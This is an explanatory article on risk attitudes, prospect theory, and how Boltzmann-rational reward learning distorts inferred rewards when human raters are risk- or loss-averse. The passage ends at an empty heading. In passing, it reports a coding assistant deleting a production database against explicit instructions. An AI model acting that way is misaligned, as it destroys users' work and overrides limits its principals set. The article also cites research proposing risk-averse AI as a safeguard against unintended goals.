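# Human risk attitudes and the models of rationality used to learn from human feedback

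## Learning from choices with uncertain results

Reward learning is a family of methods by which an AI system infers what people want from what they choose. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, normally starts from a reward function, a rule that scores how good each outcome is, and the system learns to collect as much reward as it can. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write this rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The programmer would have to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough definition often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. Reward learning instead infers the rule from human behaviour, which requires an assumption about how people choose. The usual assumption fits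 badly when people cannot be sure what their choice will lead to.

### Comparisons and demonstrations

Christiano and colleagues cut an agent's behaviour into clips of one or two seconds and showed them to contractors in pairs. The contractor picked the better clip, called the two equal, or declined to compare them. They trained a neural network to estimate rewards that predicted the contractors' picks, while the agent trained on the current estimates and produced new clips. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Developers of language models adopted the method, using pairs of written answers instead of clips, and *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) still describes it as the standard approach.

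An older method, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), learns from demonstrations. A person performs the task, and the learner looks for a reward function under which that behavior would be sensible. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, trace the idea to control theory in the 1960s and say it entered AI with a paper by Ng and Russell in 2000. Early versions assumed that the demonstrator was perfect, but researchers soon allowed for mistakes.

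Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) pointed out in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that in both comparisons and demonstrations, a person picks one option from a set. In a comparison, the set is the two clips on the screen. In a demonstration, it is every path the person could have taken, though nobody lists them. Switching a robot off is also a choice, since the person could have let it carry on. Each choice is evidence for the reward functions under which the chosen option scores higher than the others.

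### Why an agent's behaviour is a lottery

Decision theorists call an option with an uncertain result a lottery, and describe it by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. A ticket that pays $130 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise is a lottery, and so is a robot's attempt to pick up a glass. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) represents human actions this way, as lists of consequences, each with a probability and a reward.

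Software agents also get uncertain results, even without physical accidents. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) had an agent built on GPT-5 attempt the same desktop-computer tasks ten times each. It solved about 78% of them at least once but only about 36% all ten times. Newer models are still inconsistent. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) looked at five runs per task on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line jobs with pass-or-fail tests. Depending on the model, between 27% and 42% of tasks were passed on some runs and failed on others. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 43 tasks on the run of record but failed 21 of those at least once across the five runs. The runs came from public leaderboard entries with differing set-ups, which makes them a poor basis for ranking the models, but those differences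 are unlikely to explain the variation within each entry.

An AI agent's results can still vary when engineers switch off the deliberate randomness in how its model picks words. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) switched it off wherever the model allowed it, and identical tasks still ended differently from run to run. They also worry about what an average success rate leaves out. One of their examples is a Replit coding assistant that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

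Suppose agent A saves its user one hour on every run. Agent B saves three hours on 99 runs out of 100 and destroys 197 hours of work on the other run. Both save an average of one hour per run, but they differ in risk posture, which is how an agent actually trades off average reward against spread and rare bad outcomes. Most users would care which agent they got.

### Expected utility and the three risk attitudes

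The expected value of a lottery is the average of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The $130 ticket has an expected value of 0.8 × $130 = $104. Kwon and colleagues compare it with a guaranteed $100 and note that people tend to take the $100, giving up $4 on average.

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, has room for that. It replaces each outcome by its utility, a number for how much the person values it, and averages the utilities instead:

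EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here the x's are the outcomes of lottery L and the p's are their probabilities. If the utility of money is its square root, each extra dollar adds a little less utility than the one before, and the sure $100 has utility 10. The ticket has expected utility 0.8 × √130, or about 9.12, so the person takes the sure $100. The same person would swap the ticket for any sure amount above $83.20, because the square root of 83.20 is about 9.12.

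A curve that flattens out in this way is called concave, and it makes a person risk-averse, meaning they prefer a sure amount to a lottery with the same average. A person with a straight-line utility is risk-neutral and values the ticket the same as a sure $104. A convex utility, one that gets steeper, makes a person risk-seeking. If utility were the square of the money, the ticket's expected utility would be 13,520, compared with 10,816 for a sure $104.

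A ranking of outcomes is not enough to determine the best choice when results are uncertain. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows this with the decision whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Suppose staying dry with the umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has 0, and staying dry without the umbrella has 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it at home has 4. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the ranking is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4. A system that will act under uncertainty therefore has to learn how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better.

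### The Boltzmann model

People do not choose with the consistency of a formula, and a learner that took every choice as final proof would be thrown by a single slip. The usual remedy is the Boltzmann model, also called noisy-rational or logit. It makes the probability of choosing option A proportional to exp(β × V(A)), where V(A) is the expected reward of A:

P(A) = exp(β·V(A)) / Σ exp(β·V(X)), summed over all options X

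The rationality parameter β says how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows without limit they always choose the best. With two options the formula shrinks to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(V(A) − V(B))))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Christiano and colleagues took from statistics. They compare it to chess ratings, where the gap in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that economists call it the binary logit.

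If A is the ticket, B is the sure $100, and reward is counted in dollars, then V(A) − V(B) is 4. With β = 0.1 the person takes the ticket 60% of the time, and with β = 1 about 98% of the time. The size of β is meaningful only relative to the units of reward, so if reward is counted in cents, a β one hundredth as large gives the same predictions.

The standard model treats the person as risk-neutral in reward because V is an average over outcomes. Two options with the same average reward are equally likely to be chosen, however much their results vary. If reward is counted in hours saved, agents A and B from the earlier example would each have a 50% chance of being chosen, whatever the value of β.

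That is a narrower claim than risk neutrality about money. If the learner can make reward the square root of dollars, the sure $100 has the higher expected reward, and with β = 1 the person takes it 71% of the time. A sufficiently flexible reward function can therefore account for some risk aversion, but it can also misrepresent what the person values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), in its entry on rivals to expected utility, gives the example of two people who both prefer one cup of coffee to a coin flip between none and two. One of them cannot tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting some coffee. A learner restricted to expected reward has to conclude, for both, that the second cup is worth less than the first. It would then undervalue the second cup when getting coffee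 for the second person, even with no gamble involved.

How often people face lotteries when they give feedback depends on the set-up. A finished clip shows a single outcome, and Jeon and colleagues observe that the formula is often simplified to that case, which removes the averaging over outcomes. But in demonstrations, Ghosal and colleagues note, a person acting in an unpredictable world can choose only the next action, not the whole path, and must judge that action by where it might lead. People choosing between plans must also consider where each might lead. People rating clips may do so too, since a viewer who watches a car overtake safely on a blind bend can still mark it down for the crash that might have followed.

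### Risk attitude and noise

Noise is random error, such as a misread screen, a slip of the finger or a hurried judgement. A noisy person who answers the same question many times will err sometimes in one direction and sometimes in the other. A risk attitude is a stable pattern, so someone who dislikes gambles will turn down the $130 ticket today and again next week, and more time to think may not change that.

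The Boltzmann model can represent noise but not a risk attitude separate from the reward function. Since β cannot be negative, the option with the higher expected reward is always at least as likely to be chosen as the alternative. Kwon and colleagues point out that the closest the model can get to a person who systematically picks the other option is to treat them as choosing at random. If someone takes the sure $100 nine times in ten and the learner counts reward in dollars, the best-fitting β is zero, which describes a very consistent person as choosing at random. Adding more noise does not help. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people make some mistakes however obvious the answer. In the ticket example with β = 1, that lowers the predicted share of ticket-takers from 98% to 93%, so the model still wrongly predicts that most people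 would take the ticket.

People do choose this way in experiments, though some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Kwon and colleagues had participants build cup towers with a robot arm. According to the Stanford AI Lab's account of the study, a stable tower earned 20 points for certain, and a tower that fell about 80% of the time earned 105 if it stood, an average of 21. Participants chose the stable tower 75% of the time. But they had learned the odds from ten practice rounds, and at a collapse rate of 81% the stable tower would have had the higher average. Some participants may therefore have been maximising their expected points after slightly overestimating the risk of collapse. The team's driving survey is less open to this objection, because some of its questions stated the probability. Thirty people imagined approaching a yellow light in a rental car that was due back, with a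 $500 ticket if they ran a red. When the chance of red was only 5%, accelerating had the higher expected reward, but most still preferred to stop. These were hypothetical questions to a small online sample, but random error alone would not produce a majority for stopping.

Reward learning depends on how the learner interprets choices with uncertain results. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that if a model cannot explain people's behaviour when the reward is known, we cannot expect to use it to infer the right reward from their behaviour.

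Researchers disagree about the remedy and have proposed four. The first is to keep the Boltzmann model and fit its noise, as Ghosal and colleagues do by estimating β from data for each type of feedback. The second is to model the distortions in human choice and remove them from the inferred reward. This typically involves cumulative prospect theory, a psychological model of choice under risk that Kwon and colleagues used to predict what a robot's human partner would do. The third, which Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* explores, is to treat the person's risk attitude as part of what they want, which the agent should learn and act on. The fourth is to set the agent's risk attitude by design, regardless of its users' attitudes. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues for making AI systems risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power, as a safeguard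 in case they end up with goals their developers never intended.

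## Prospect theory and the evidence for it

A learner that assumes people maximise expected reward can explain some of their caution by bending the reward function. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices that no amount of bending will fit. In the first, a person chooses between:

- 1A: $1 million for certain
- 1B: a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing

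In the second, the options are:

- 2A: an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing
- 2B: a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing

Many people choose 1A and 2B, a combination known as the Allais paradox. The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so we can assign utility 0 to winning nothing and utility 1 to $1 million, and write u for the utility of $5 million. Option 1A then has expected utility 1 and 1B has 0.89 + 0.10u, so anyone who prefers 1A must have u below 1.1. Option 2A has expected utility 0.11 and 2B has 0.10u, so anyone who prefers 2B must have u above 1.1. No utility function satisfies both conditions.

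The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options. Under expected utility theory, removing the same thing from both options cannot change which one is better. People who choose 1A and 2B seem to care more about the step from 99% to certainty than about the step from 10% to 11%.

Professionals also make these inconsistent choices. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave 156 money managers a version in which the payoffs depended on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. In the first problem, 68% preferred a flat $25,000 to a gamble that paid $75,000 for a change above 35 points, nothing for a change of 30 to 35, and $25,000 for anything lower. The second problem removed the $25,000 that both options paid for a change below 30, and 77% preferred the gamble. In all, 53% of the managers made the inconsistent pair of choices.

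### How much of the paradox is noise

Random error can produce a pattern similar to the Allais paradox without any unusual attitude to risk. The clearest case is the common ratio effect, which is closely related to the paradox. A person chooses between a sure amount and a lottery, then between the same prizes with every chance of winning cut by the same factor. Expected utility theory predicts the same preference both times, but people often switch from the safer option to the riskier one.

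Suppose someone follows the Boltzmann model, with utility as the reward, and takes the sure amount 80% of the time. If both options' chances of winning are cut to a quarter of what they were, the gap in expected utility also falls to a quarter, and the person takes the safer option only 59% of the time. If the two choices are independent, they will switch from safe to risky in 33% of cases and from risky to safe in 12%. An experimenter who counted switches would find the common ratio effect, even though the person's choices reflect only expected utility and noise.

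Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, recommend a stricter test that counts a violation only when the majority choice flips, because noise of this kind can pull an 80% majority down towards 50% but not below it. They applied the test to 143 studies from a 2023 survey, which had found evidence consistent with the effect in 78% of them. On the stricter test, 41% still showed the effect and 7% showed the reverse.

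In 2024, McGranaghan and colleagues asked people to put values on lotteries instead of choosing between them, and found no systematic effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid argue that noise can also bias valuations, but in their own test they found the effect in only 10% of that study's data, and the reverse in another 10%. Earlier studies mostly used a narrow range of prizes and probabilities, and the effect weakens outside it. The violations are too common to be noise alone, but they depend on which lotteries people are offered.

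### How cumulative prospect theory values a lottery

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to account for choices like these. Researchers now normally use their 1992 revision, cumulative prospect theory (CPT). CPT still multiplies the value of each outcome by a weight and adds up the results, but it changes both the values and the weights.

The first change is the reference point, the level from which people feel outcomes as gains or losses. Expected utility theory, as economists usually apply it, values outcomes by a person's final wealth. Tversky and Kahneman tested the difference with coin flips. Participants considered a flip between losing $20 and winning $50. They then said how large the prize would have to be in a second flip, with a $50 loss, to make it equally attractive. The median answer was $112, so $30 of extra loss required $62 of extra gain. The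 experimenters then added $70 to the known outcomes, which turned every loss into a gain. This time, lowering the worse outcome by $30 required raising the better outcome by only $29. If only final wealth mattered, an extra $70 should hardly have affected anyone's attitude to risk, but it moved the losses across the reference point.

The value function describes how strongly people feel each gain or loss x:

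v(x) = x^α for gains

v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses

With α below 1, the curve flattens in both directions, so the second $100 matters less than the first, whether the person is winning or losing it. The loss aversion parameter λ is how many times more a loss weighs than a gain of the same size. The median estimates in 1992 were α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. With these estimates, a gain of $100 has a value of about 57.5 and a loss of $100 has a value of about −129.5.

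Probability weighting is the next ingredient. CPT replaces a probability p with a weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 1, the weight equals the probability. The 1992 median estimates of γ were 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, which make the curve steep near 0 and 1 and shallow in between. For gains, a 5% chance gets a weight of 0.13, a 50% chance gets 0.42 and a 95% chance gets 0.79.

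Applying this formula to each outcome separately causes trouble. Imagine a ticket with ten equally likely prizes of $91, $92 and so on up to $100. Each 10% chance would get a weight of 0.186, the weights would add up to 1.86, and the ticket would seem better than a sure $100 although it can never pay more. CPT avoids this by weighting cumulative probabilities. For a gain, the decision weight is

w(chance of at least this much) − w(chance of strictly more)

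and for a loss it is

w(chance of at least this bad) − w(chance of strictly worse).

For a lottery with only gains, the weights now add up to 1.

In Allais's option 1B, the $5 million gets a weight of w(0.10) = 0.186, and the $1 million gets w(0.99) − w(0.10) = 0.725. The remaining 0.088 goes to the 1% chance of nothing, which counts almost nine times as much as its probability. A person with these weights prefers 1A if $5 million has less than 1.47 times the value of $1 million, and prefers 2B if it has more than 1.05 times the value. Any ratio between 1.05 and 1.47 therefore produces both preferences under CPT, while no ratio does under expected utility theory. The 1992 value function gives a ratio outside this range. With α = 0.88, $5 million is worth 4.1 times as much as $1 million, so the formula predicts a preference for 1B. Participants in the 1992 experiment valued lotteries of a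 few hundred dollars at most, and a curve that fits those amounts may not fit millions.

### A lottery worked through

Tversky and Kahneman illustrate the method with a game in which a player rolls a die, receives the number shown in dollars if it is even, and pays that number if it is odd. The expected value is a gain of 50 cents. With the 1992 medians, the calculation goes as follows:

| Outcome | Probability | Decision weight | Value | Weight × value |
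|---|---|---|---|---|
| +$6 | 0.167 | 0.239 | 4.84 | 1.16 |
| +$4 | 0.167 | 0.097 | 3.39 | 0.33 |
| +$2 | 0.167 | 0.085 | 1.84 | 0.16 |
| −$1 | 0.167 | 0.105 | −2.25 | −0.24 |
| −$3 | 0.167 | 0.119 | −5.92 | −0.70 |
| −$5 | 0.167 | 0.231 | −9.27 | −2.14 |

The chance of winning at least $4 is one third, which has a weight of w = 0.336. Subtracting the weight for winning more than $4, which is 0.239, gives $4 a weight of 0.097. The largest gain and the largest loss each get more than twice the weight of most outcomes between them, although all six are equally likely.

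The total is −1.44, which is also the value of losing about 60 cents for certain. A person with these parameters would therefore pay up to about 60 cents to avoid a game that favours them on average. Most of the reluctance comes from loss aversion, since with λ = 1 and everything else unchanged, the total would be 0.27.

### The fourfold pattern

In prospect theory, a lottery that pays x with probability p and nothing otherwise is as attractive as a sure payment of x · w(p)^(1/α). This payment exceeds the lottery's expected value when w(p) is greater than p^α. With the 1992 parameters for gains, the model therefore predicts risk-seeking choices when p is below about 0.24 and risk-averse choices when it is higher. In the experiment, the median participant valued a 25% chance of $100 at $25, its expected value.

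For losses, the same inequality has the opposite meaning. A person who overweights a small chance of losing will pay more than the expected loss to be rid of it, and a person who underweights a large chance will gamble to avoid a sure loss. The result is four combinations:

| Lottery | Expected value | CPT prediction | Median participant, 1992 | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning $100 | $5 | $10 | $14 | Risk-seeking |
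| 95% chance of winning $100 | $95 | $77 | $78 | Risk-averse |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 | −$8 | Risk-averse |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$83 | −$84 | Risk-seeking |

Someone with this pattern buys both lottery tickets and insurance. No single label such as "cautious" describes them, and a learner trained on only one row of the table would mispredict choices in the other rows.

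### The original experiments and the replication

The 1979 theory rested on hypothetical choices between pairs of options, made by university students and staff in Israel, Sweden and the United States. Between 64 and 141 people answered each question. For the 1992 study, Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford for three one-hour sessions. A computer displayed a lottery and a list of sure amounts, and the student chose between the lottery and each amount. A second list, with more closely spaced amounts, then narrowed down the point at which the student switched between the lottery and the sure amount. All 25 were mostly risk-averse for likely gains and mostly risk-seeking for likely losses, and 22 showed the entire fourfold pattern.

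The students received a flat fee, so their answers did not affect their pay. Higher stakes did not remove the effect at low probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman cite an experiment in which students in Beijing could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session, and still valued a 5% chance of a prize at three times its expected value. However, the experiment found little risk aversion for likely gains. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to its use of selling prices, which people tend to set high.

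Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger test in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, putting 17 of the 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. The results matched the originals for 94% of the questions and for 12 of the 13 comparisons between questions, though most of the effects were smaller than in 1979. The weakest was the reflection effect, the switch from avoiding risk to seeking it when gains become losses. One of the comparisons that tested it replicated in only 16% of the countries.

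*Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms* reports a similar result from a separate replication of a 1986 problem. In it, 84% of participants were risk-averse for gains, and a smaller majority, 56%, still chose the safer option for losses.

Ruggeri and colleagues also report that prospect theory can account for 91% of the choices in their data. That figure overstates the evidence for the theory, since any choice that fits expected utility also counts as fitting prospect theory. A fairer comparison is between the 47% that fit only prospect theory and the 9% that fit neither theory.

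### What a successful replication leaves open

In Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *Global Study Confirms Influential Theory Behind Loss Aversion*, Ruggeri calls the results compelling evidence for continuing to treat prospect theory as a viable explanation of individual behaviour. Nilsson and Juslin dispute this in *Replications will not help*. They accept that the choices replicate, but argue that this does not show that people make them through the mental processes the theory describes. Simulations have reproduced the 1979 results with quite different processes. Individuals also tend to show not much more than half of the paradoxes the theory predicts, so a pattern that is clear across a group may describe few of the people in it.

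They add that choices between money lotteries measure stable risk preferences poorly and may largely reflect how well people handle numbers and probabilities. Other researchers go further and attribute the patterns to the complexity of the lotteries.

How much the objection matters for reward learning depends on how the theory is used. The choices replicate well, so a designer can rely on them to judge whether raters as a group depart from expected reward. But a designer who fits α, λ and γ to one user and treats them as facts about that user's mind is relying on a part of the theory that the replication did not test.

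### How strong loss aversion is

Measuring loss aversion requires lotteries that mix gains and losses, because λ cancels out when every outcome is a loss. For years, researchers used the estimate of 2.25 from the 25 students. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.820 to 2.102. The interval excludes both 2.25 and 1, the value for a person who weighs losses and gains equally.

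Estimates of loss aversion vary widely around the average. In the 2021 working paper by Brown and colleagues, the median of the raw estimates is only 1.69, and the study features they recorded explain about 14% of the variation between estimates. Unpublished papers gave values about 0.27 lower than published ones, which could be a sign of publication bias, although the difference was not statistically significant. An earlier meta-analysis reanalysed the raw data from 17 articles with a single version of CPT and found an average of 1.31. People do seem to be loss averse on average, but a designer who needs a number could defend anything from 1.3 to 2.1.

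Even a correct λ does not determine which gambles people will accept. The median participant in the 1992 study wanted a possible gain of $202 to accept an even chance of losing $100. The formula gives $274 with the 1992 median parameters, because the value function's curvature and the probability weights also raise the required gain. A set of median parameters need not describe any particular person, or even the median choice.

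### Differences between people

Risk attitudes differ between people, and one person's can vary from day to day. When Tversky and Kahneman repeated some lotteries in a later session, the correlation between the two sets of valuations averaged 0.55. They also found no general trait of risk aversion. People's caution about likely gains was almost unrelated to their caution about unlikely losses, and those who were more risk-averse about likely gains tended weakly to be more risk-seeking about likely losses. A learner therefore cannot measure a user's caution in one kind of choice and assume it applies to the others.

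The differences matter most for very rare events. The weighting formula fits well for probabilities between 5% and 95%, but Tversky and Kahneman warn that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them altogether. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) extrapolates to a one-in-a-million chance from parameters that Gonzalez and Wu estimated in 1999 for a slightly different formula. The median parameters overweight that chance by a factor of 2,000, and those of the most extreme participant by a factor of 30,000. The 1992 formula gives a factor of about 220. No existing experiment can settle which is closest, because researchers have not measured weights for probabilities below 1%, a range that includes many of the accidents people worry about with AI agents.

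### Learning the odds by watching

In nearly all of these experiments, participants read the probabilities. Outside the laboratory, people more often learn probabilities from experience, and they then tend to choose as if rare events were less likely than they are. Psychologists call this the description–experience gap. *Feedback Influences Discriminability and Attractiveness Components of Probability Weighting in Descriptive Choice* notes that earlier studies found no difference in the value function between the two settings, which suggests the gap lies in how people treat probabilities.

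Part of the explanation is that someone who samples a lottery ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing an outcome with a probability of 5%. Those who do see it will overestimate how common it is, but most people will underestimate it. Memory may add to this underestimation if people rely mainly on the latest results.

Participants in Kwon and colleagues' cup-tower experiment, who learned the odds from practice rounds and mostly chose the stable tower, may have underweighted the unstable tower's 20% chance of success. With the 1992 median parameters, CPT overweights that chance and so values the unstable tower more highly, at 15.7 against 14.0. Underweighting it would push people towards the stable tower.

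Raters who judge an AI agent by watching it are in the same position. In the earlier example, agent A saves an hour on every run, while agent B saves three but destroys 197 hours of work on one run in 100. A rater who reads these odds and weighs them as the 1992 medians imply gives A a value of 1 and B a value of −6.9, and would rather have no agent than B. A rater who watches 20 runs of each has an 82% chance of seeing no failure. If that happens, the rater sees B save three times as much work on every run and prefers it, even if the two raters feel the same about lost work.

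Applying the standard CPT correction to the second rater makes the learner's estimate of their preferences less accurate. The correction assumes that the rater overweighted the 1% chance of disaster and chose B anyway, so the learner infers that losing 197 hours hardly bothers them. To interpret the choice correctly, the learner needs a record of what the rater saw, as well as the agent's true failure rate.

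## How the Boltzmann model misreads risk attitudes

When a person's choice does not maximise expected reward, a Boltzmann learner can either change its estimate of the rewards or lower β and treat the choice as a mistake. In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) point out that ordinary IRL captures a person's risk attitude only indirectly, through the reward function. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) expect the resulting reward to mix up what people value with how they weigh uncertainty.

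### A crash that seems ten times too costly

Suppose a person (the judge) chooses between two routes. The slow route is worth 5 for certain. The fast route is worth 10, but 1% of trips end in a crash, which brings a loss of C instead. The learner knows every number except C, which it must infer from the judge's choices. The judge knows the odds, treats zero as the reference point and values lotteries according to CPT with the 1992 median parameters. The choices are noisy, as in Kwon and colleagues' version of CPT, so a judge who values two options equally picks each half the time.

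The slow route has a value of 5^0.88, or 4.12. On the fast route, the 99% chance of gaining 10 gets a weight of 0.912 and the 1% chance of a crash gets a weight of 0.0397, so its value is

0.912 × 10^0.88 − 0.0397 × 2.25 × C^0.88

This equals 4.12 when C is about 50. A judge who loses 50 in a crash therefore splits evenly between the routes.

The learner sees the even split and applies the Boltzmann formula. For any positive β, the formula gives 50% only when the expected rewards are equal:

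0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × C = 5

The solution is C = 490, almost ten times the true cost. More answers to the same question would narrow the learner's estimate around 490. Testing the learned reward on new questions would not reveal the mistake either if the fast route kept a 1% crash risk and the same two outcomes, because a cost of 490 correctly predicts when the judge will switch to a sure reward.

Probability weighting contributes most to the gap. A judge who differed from a risk-neutral person only in probability weighting would be indifferent at a cost of 104, compared with 218 for one who differed only in loss aversion. The curvature of the value function has the opposite effect because it makes a very large loss feel less bad than its size suggests. A judge who differed only in curvature would be indifferent at about 750, so the learner's answer of 490 would be too low.

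The error remains under reasonable changes to the assumptions. With a loss aversion of 1.3, near the bottom of the published averages, the judge is indifferent between the routes when a crash means a loss of 93. If the judge treats the slow route's 5 as the reference point, the figure is 65. A 1% risk lies outside the range where the weighting formula fits well, but raising it to 5% hardly helps, because the judge is then indifferent at a loss of 10 and the learner infers 90. The error changes direction for people who ignore rare events altogether. They take the fast route however bad a crash would be, so the learner concludes that crashes do little harm.

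An agent that has learned a loss of 490 for a crash will be too cautious in other situations. Suppose it must choose between a certain loss of 30 and a 50% chance of the same crash, with otherwise no loss. With the true loss of 50, the risky option loses 25 on average, so an agent maximising expected reward would take it, as would the judge. The learned agent calculates an average loss of 245 and accepts the certain loss of 30. Its learned value treats the judge's caution about a rare crash as a measure of how bad the crash is, so the agent is also cautious when crashes are common, even though the judge is not.

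In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) reach a similar conclusion in general terms. They analyse how far behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward becomes inaccurate, and find that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

### The opposite error

If the learner's data come from the second kind of question, it makes the crash too cheap. A judge with the same CPT parameters now chooses between a sure loss of 30 and a 50% chance of losing C. Loss aversion cancels out here. The 50% chance gets a weight of only 0.454, and the judge is indifferent when

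0.454 × C^0.88 = 30^0.88

The solution is a cost of about 74. The learner sets 0.5 × C equal to 30 and infers 60.

The judge is gambling to escape a sure loss, a tendency that Kahneman and Tversky described in *Prospect Theory* in 1979. A Boltzmann learner can fit this choice only by estimating that the possible loss is small.

An agent that has learned a crash penalty of 60 will take too much risk on the original pair of routes. It takes the fast route whenever the crash risk is below 7.1%, while an agent with the correct penalty of 74 would take it only below 6.0%. At a risk of 6.5%, the first agent wrongly takes the fast route, which the judge would have refused even at 1%.

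### Why the questions matter

The learner can make both errors about the same judge and the same crash, although the true loss from the crash differed between the two examples. In the table below, the crash always causes a loss of 50. The judge states the largest certain loss they would accept to avoid a given risk of the crash, and the learner divides that amount by the probability of the crash to estimate the loss it would cause.

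| Risk of the crash | Most the judge would pay | Cost the learner infers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.28 | 128 |
| 5% | 4.13 | 83 |
| 25% | 12.4 | 50 |
| 50% | 20.4 | 41 |
| 95% | 41.6 | 44 |

The learner estimates the cost correctly when the risk is about 25%, because the weighting and the curvature cancel out there. It overestimates the cost at lower risks and underestimates it at higher ones. The route question also has a 1% risk, but it led to an estimate of 490 instead of 128 because it set a possible loss against a gain, which triggers loss aversion. The learner's estimate for a crash that costs 50 can range from 41 to 490, depending only on how someone phrases the question.

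When the data mix the two questions, the learner's estimate is a compromise that depends on their proportions. Suppose the learner keeps β fixed at 0.01 and the judge's answers split evenly at the amounts in the table for 5% and 50%. With equal numbers of both questions, the best-fitting cost is 41, which is too low, because the questions about the 50% risk involve larger sums and dominate the fit. With 99 questions about the 5% risk for every one about the 50% risk, it is 62, which is too high, even though the judge has not changed.

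Two general results explain why. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* proves that fitting a Bradley–Terry model finds the closest available match to the person's choice probabilities, weighting each pair of options by how often it appears in the data. If the model can match the probabilities exactly, these weights make no difference in the long run. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that if the model cannot match them exactly, the best-fitting reward depends on which options the data includes.

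Making the agent a little bolder in every situation would therefore not fix the problem, because the change that corrects a reward learned from questions about rare accidents would worsen one learned from questions about likely losses.

### When consistency looks like randomness

In the examples so far, the learner could adjust its estimate of the rewards to fit the choices. Sometimes the rewards are already known, for instance because an experimenter set them, and the goal is to measure how reliable the person is. The learner can then adjust only β.

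Suppose a share k of choices go to the option with the higher average reward, and the gap between the two averages is d. The value of β that fits best is

β = ln(k / (1 − k)) / d

In Kwon and colleagues' cup-tower study, people chose the unstable tower only 25% of the time, although it averaged one point more. The formula gives a β of ln(1/3), or about −1.1. The standard model does not allow a negative β, so the best available value is zero, as it was for the person who kept refusing the $130 ticket.

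Kwon and colleagues repeatedly fitted the noisy-rational model to data from the online version of the task, where participants overwhelmingly chose the stable tower, and measured its prediction error on a logarithmic scale. The error had a spread of only 0.01, as one would expect if every fit ended up at or near zero.

A learner that uses this β on a new task will learn nothing from the choices it observes. When β is zero, every choice has the same probability under every reward function, so no choice is evidence for one reward function over another. Ghosal and colleagues note that a learner that starts with equal belief in all reward functions will end with the same beliefs.

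The damage is harder to notice when there are several raters. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes adjusting β to give reliable feedback more weight than unreliable feedback. If the learner measures each rater's β on risky questions with known rewards, it will give no weight to raters who consistently prefer safe options. The final reward would then come from the remaining raters, who may also differ from the excluded ones in what else they value.

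Allowing negative values of β does not solve the problem. Jeon and colleagues extend β to minus infinity to describe an "anti-rational" person, who reliably picks the worst option. A β of −1.1 fits the choice between the towers perfectly, but it also predicts that the same people would almost always choose to receive nothing rather than a guaranteed 20 points.

Adding easier questions makes β positive again, but the model still mispredicts risky choices. In Kwon and colleagues' driving survey, people chose the better option in 93% of trials where the expected rewards were far apart. Suppose a learner combines the tower question with an equal number of questions where the expected rewards differ by 20 points and people choose correctly 93% of the time. The best-fitting β is then 0.12. The model predicts the easy choices well, but it predicts that 53% of people would build the unstable tower,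 when only 25% did.

Consistent behaviour can also look random because the standard model takes no account of what happened earlier. Lazzati and Metelli imagine someone who can take a sure €50 or a gamble that sometimes pays €150 and sometimes nothing. They expect most people to take the €50 if they have earned nothing so far, and to gamble if they already have €1,000. If both situations are equally common in the data, someone who does this appears to choose at random, gambling half the time. The learner must then infer that the two options have the same expected reward or that β is zero.

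### Noise that turns into curvature

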